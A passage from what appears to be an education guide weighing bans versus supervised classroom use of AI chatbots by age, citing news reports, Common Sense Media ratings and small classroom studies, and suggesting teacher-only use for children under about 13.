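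Klein (2026) explains in the Education Week article *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* why such bans are hard to enforce. Google Search now summarises results with AI by default, so Los Angeles told students not to interact with the summaries. In Common Sense Media's tests, Google's AI search features completed all 180 homework assignments they were given. A New York parent who campaigns for restrictions told Klein that giving up because AI is everywhere is "a lazy argument" and that restrictions can push companies to remove harmful features.

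#### The case for keeping younger students away

Younger children have more basic skills still to learn and less knowledge to help them catch a wrong answer. They may also struggle to type what confuses them, which gives a tutor little information. There is little evidence of benefits to weigh against these risks. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said at a press conference that he had yet to see a study showing that AI helps elementary and middle-school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The Tennessee experiment with the chatbot that appeared unprompted may be an exception, but its gain was slight.

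Safety and privacy are separate concerns. Common Sense Media rated the school version of Gemini "high risk", partly because it treated sixth-graders and high-school seniors alike and missed signs of mental illness. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 250 doctors, child-development experts and advocacy organisations have asked for a five-year moratorium in all grades.

#### The case for supervised use

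Banning models on school devices stops only the use that teachers can see. The principal of an Ohio high school that has switched Gemini off told Jiang that nearly all of his students could already access it on their phones. The ALEKS records also suggest that copying is easiest on homework.

Students also need to learn to question a chatbot's answers, and the French workshop suggests that 13- to 15-year-olds can get better at it in two hours. A former head of Chicago's schools warns in Axios that broad bans could take useful tools away from children with special needs and those learning English.

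#### Choosing for a class

No trial has compared ages directly, so the evidence doesn't support a particular age cut-off. An elementary-school principal in North Carolina told Jiang that access should depend on students' skills as well as their age. The results from the British pupils fit this view, since they caught more of the robot's mistakes when their own answer was right. A student who can solve an easier version of a problem alone has something to compare the chatbot's answer with.

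If students are under about 13, it seems sensible for only the teacher to use the model. The museum lesson still works this way. In minutes 15 to 25, the teacher walks around and asks the questions she would have given the tutor, starting with students who wrote 10.83. The printed answers stay the same, and no child needs an account.
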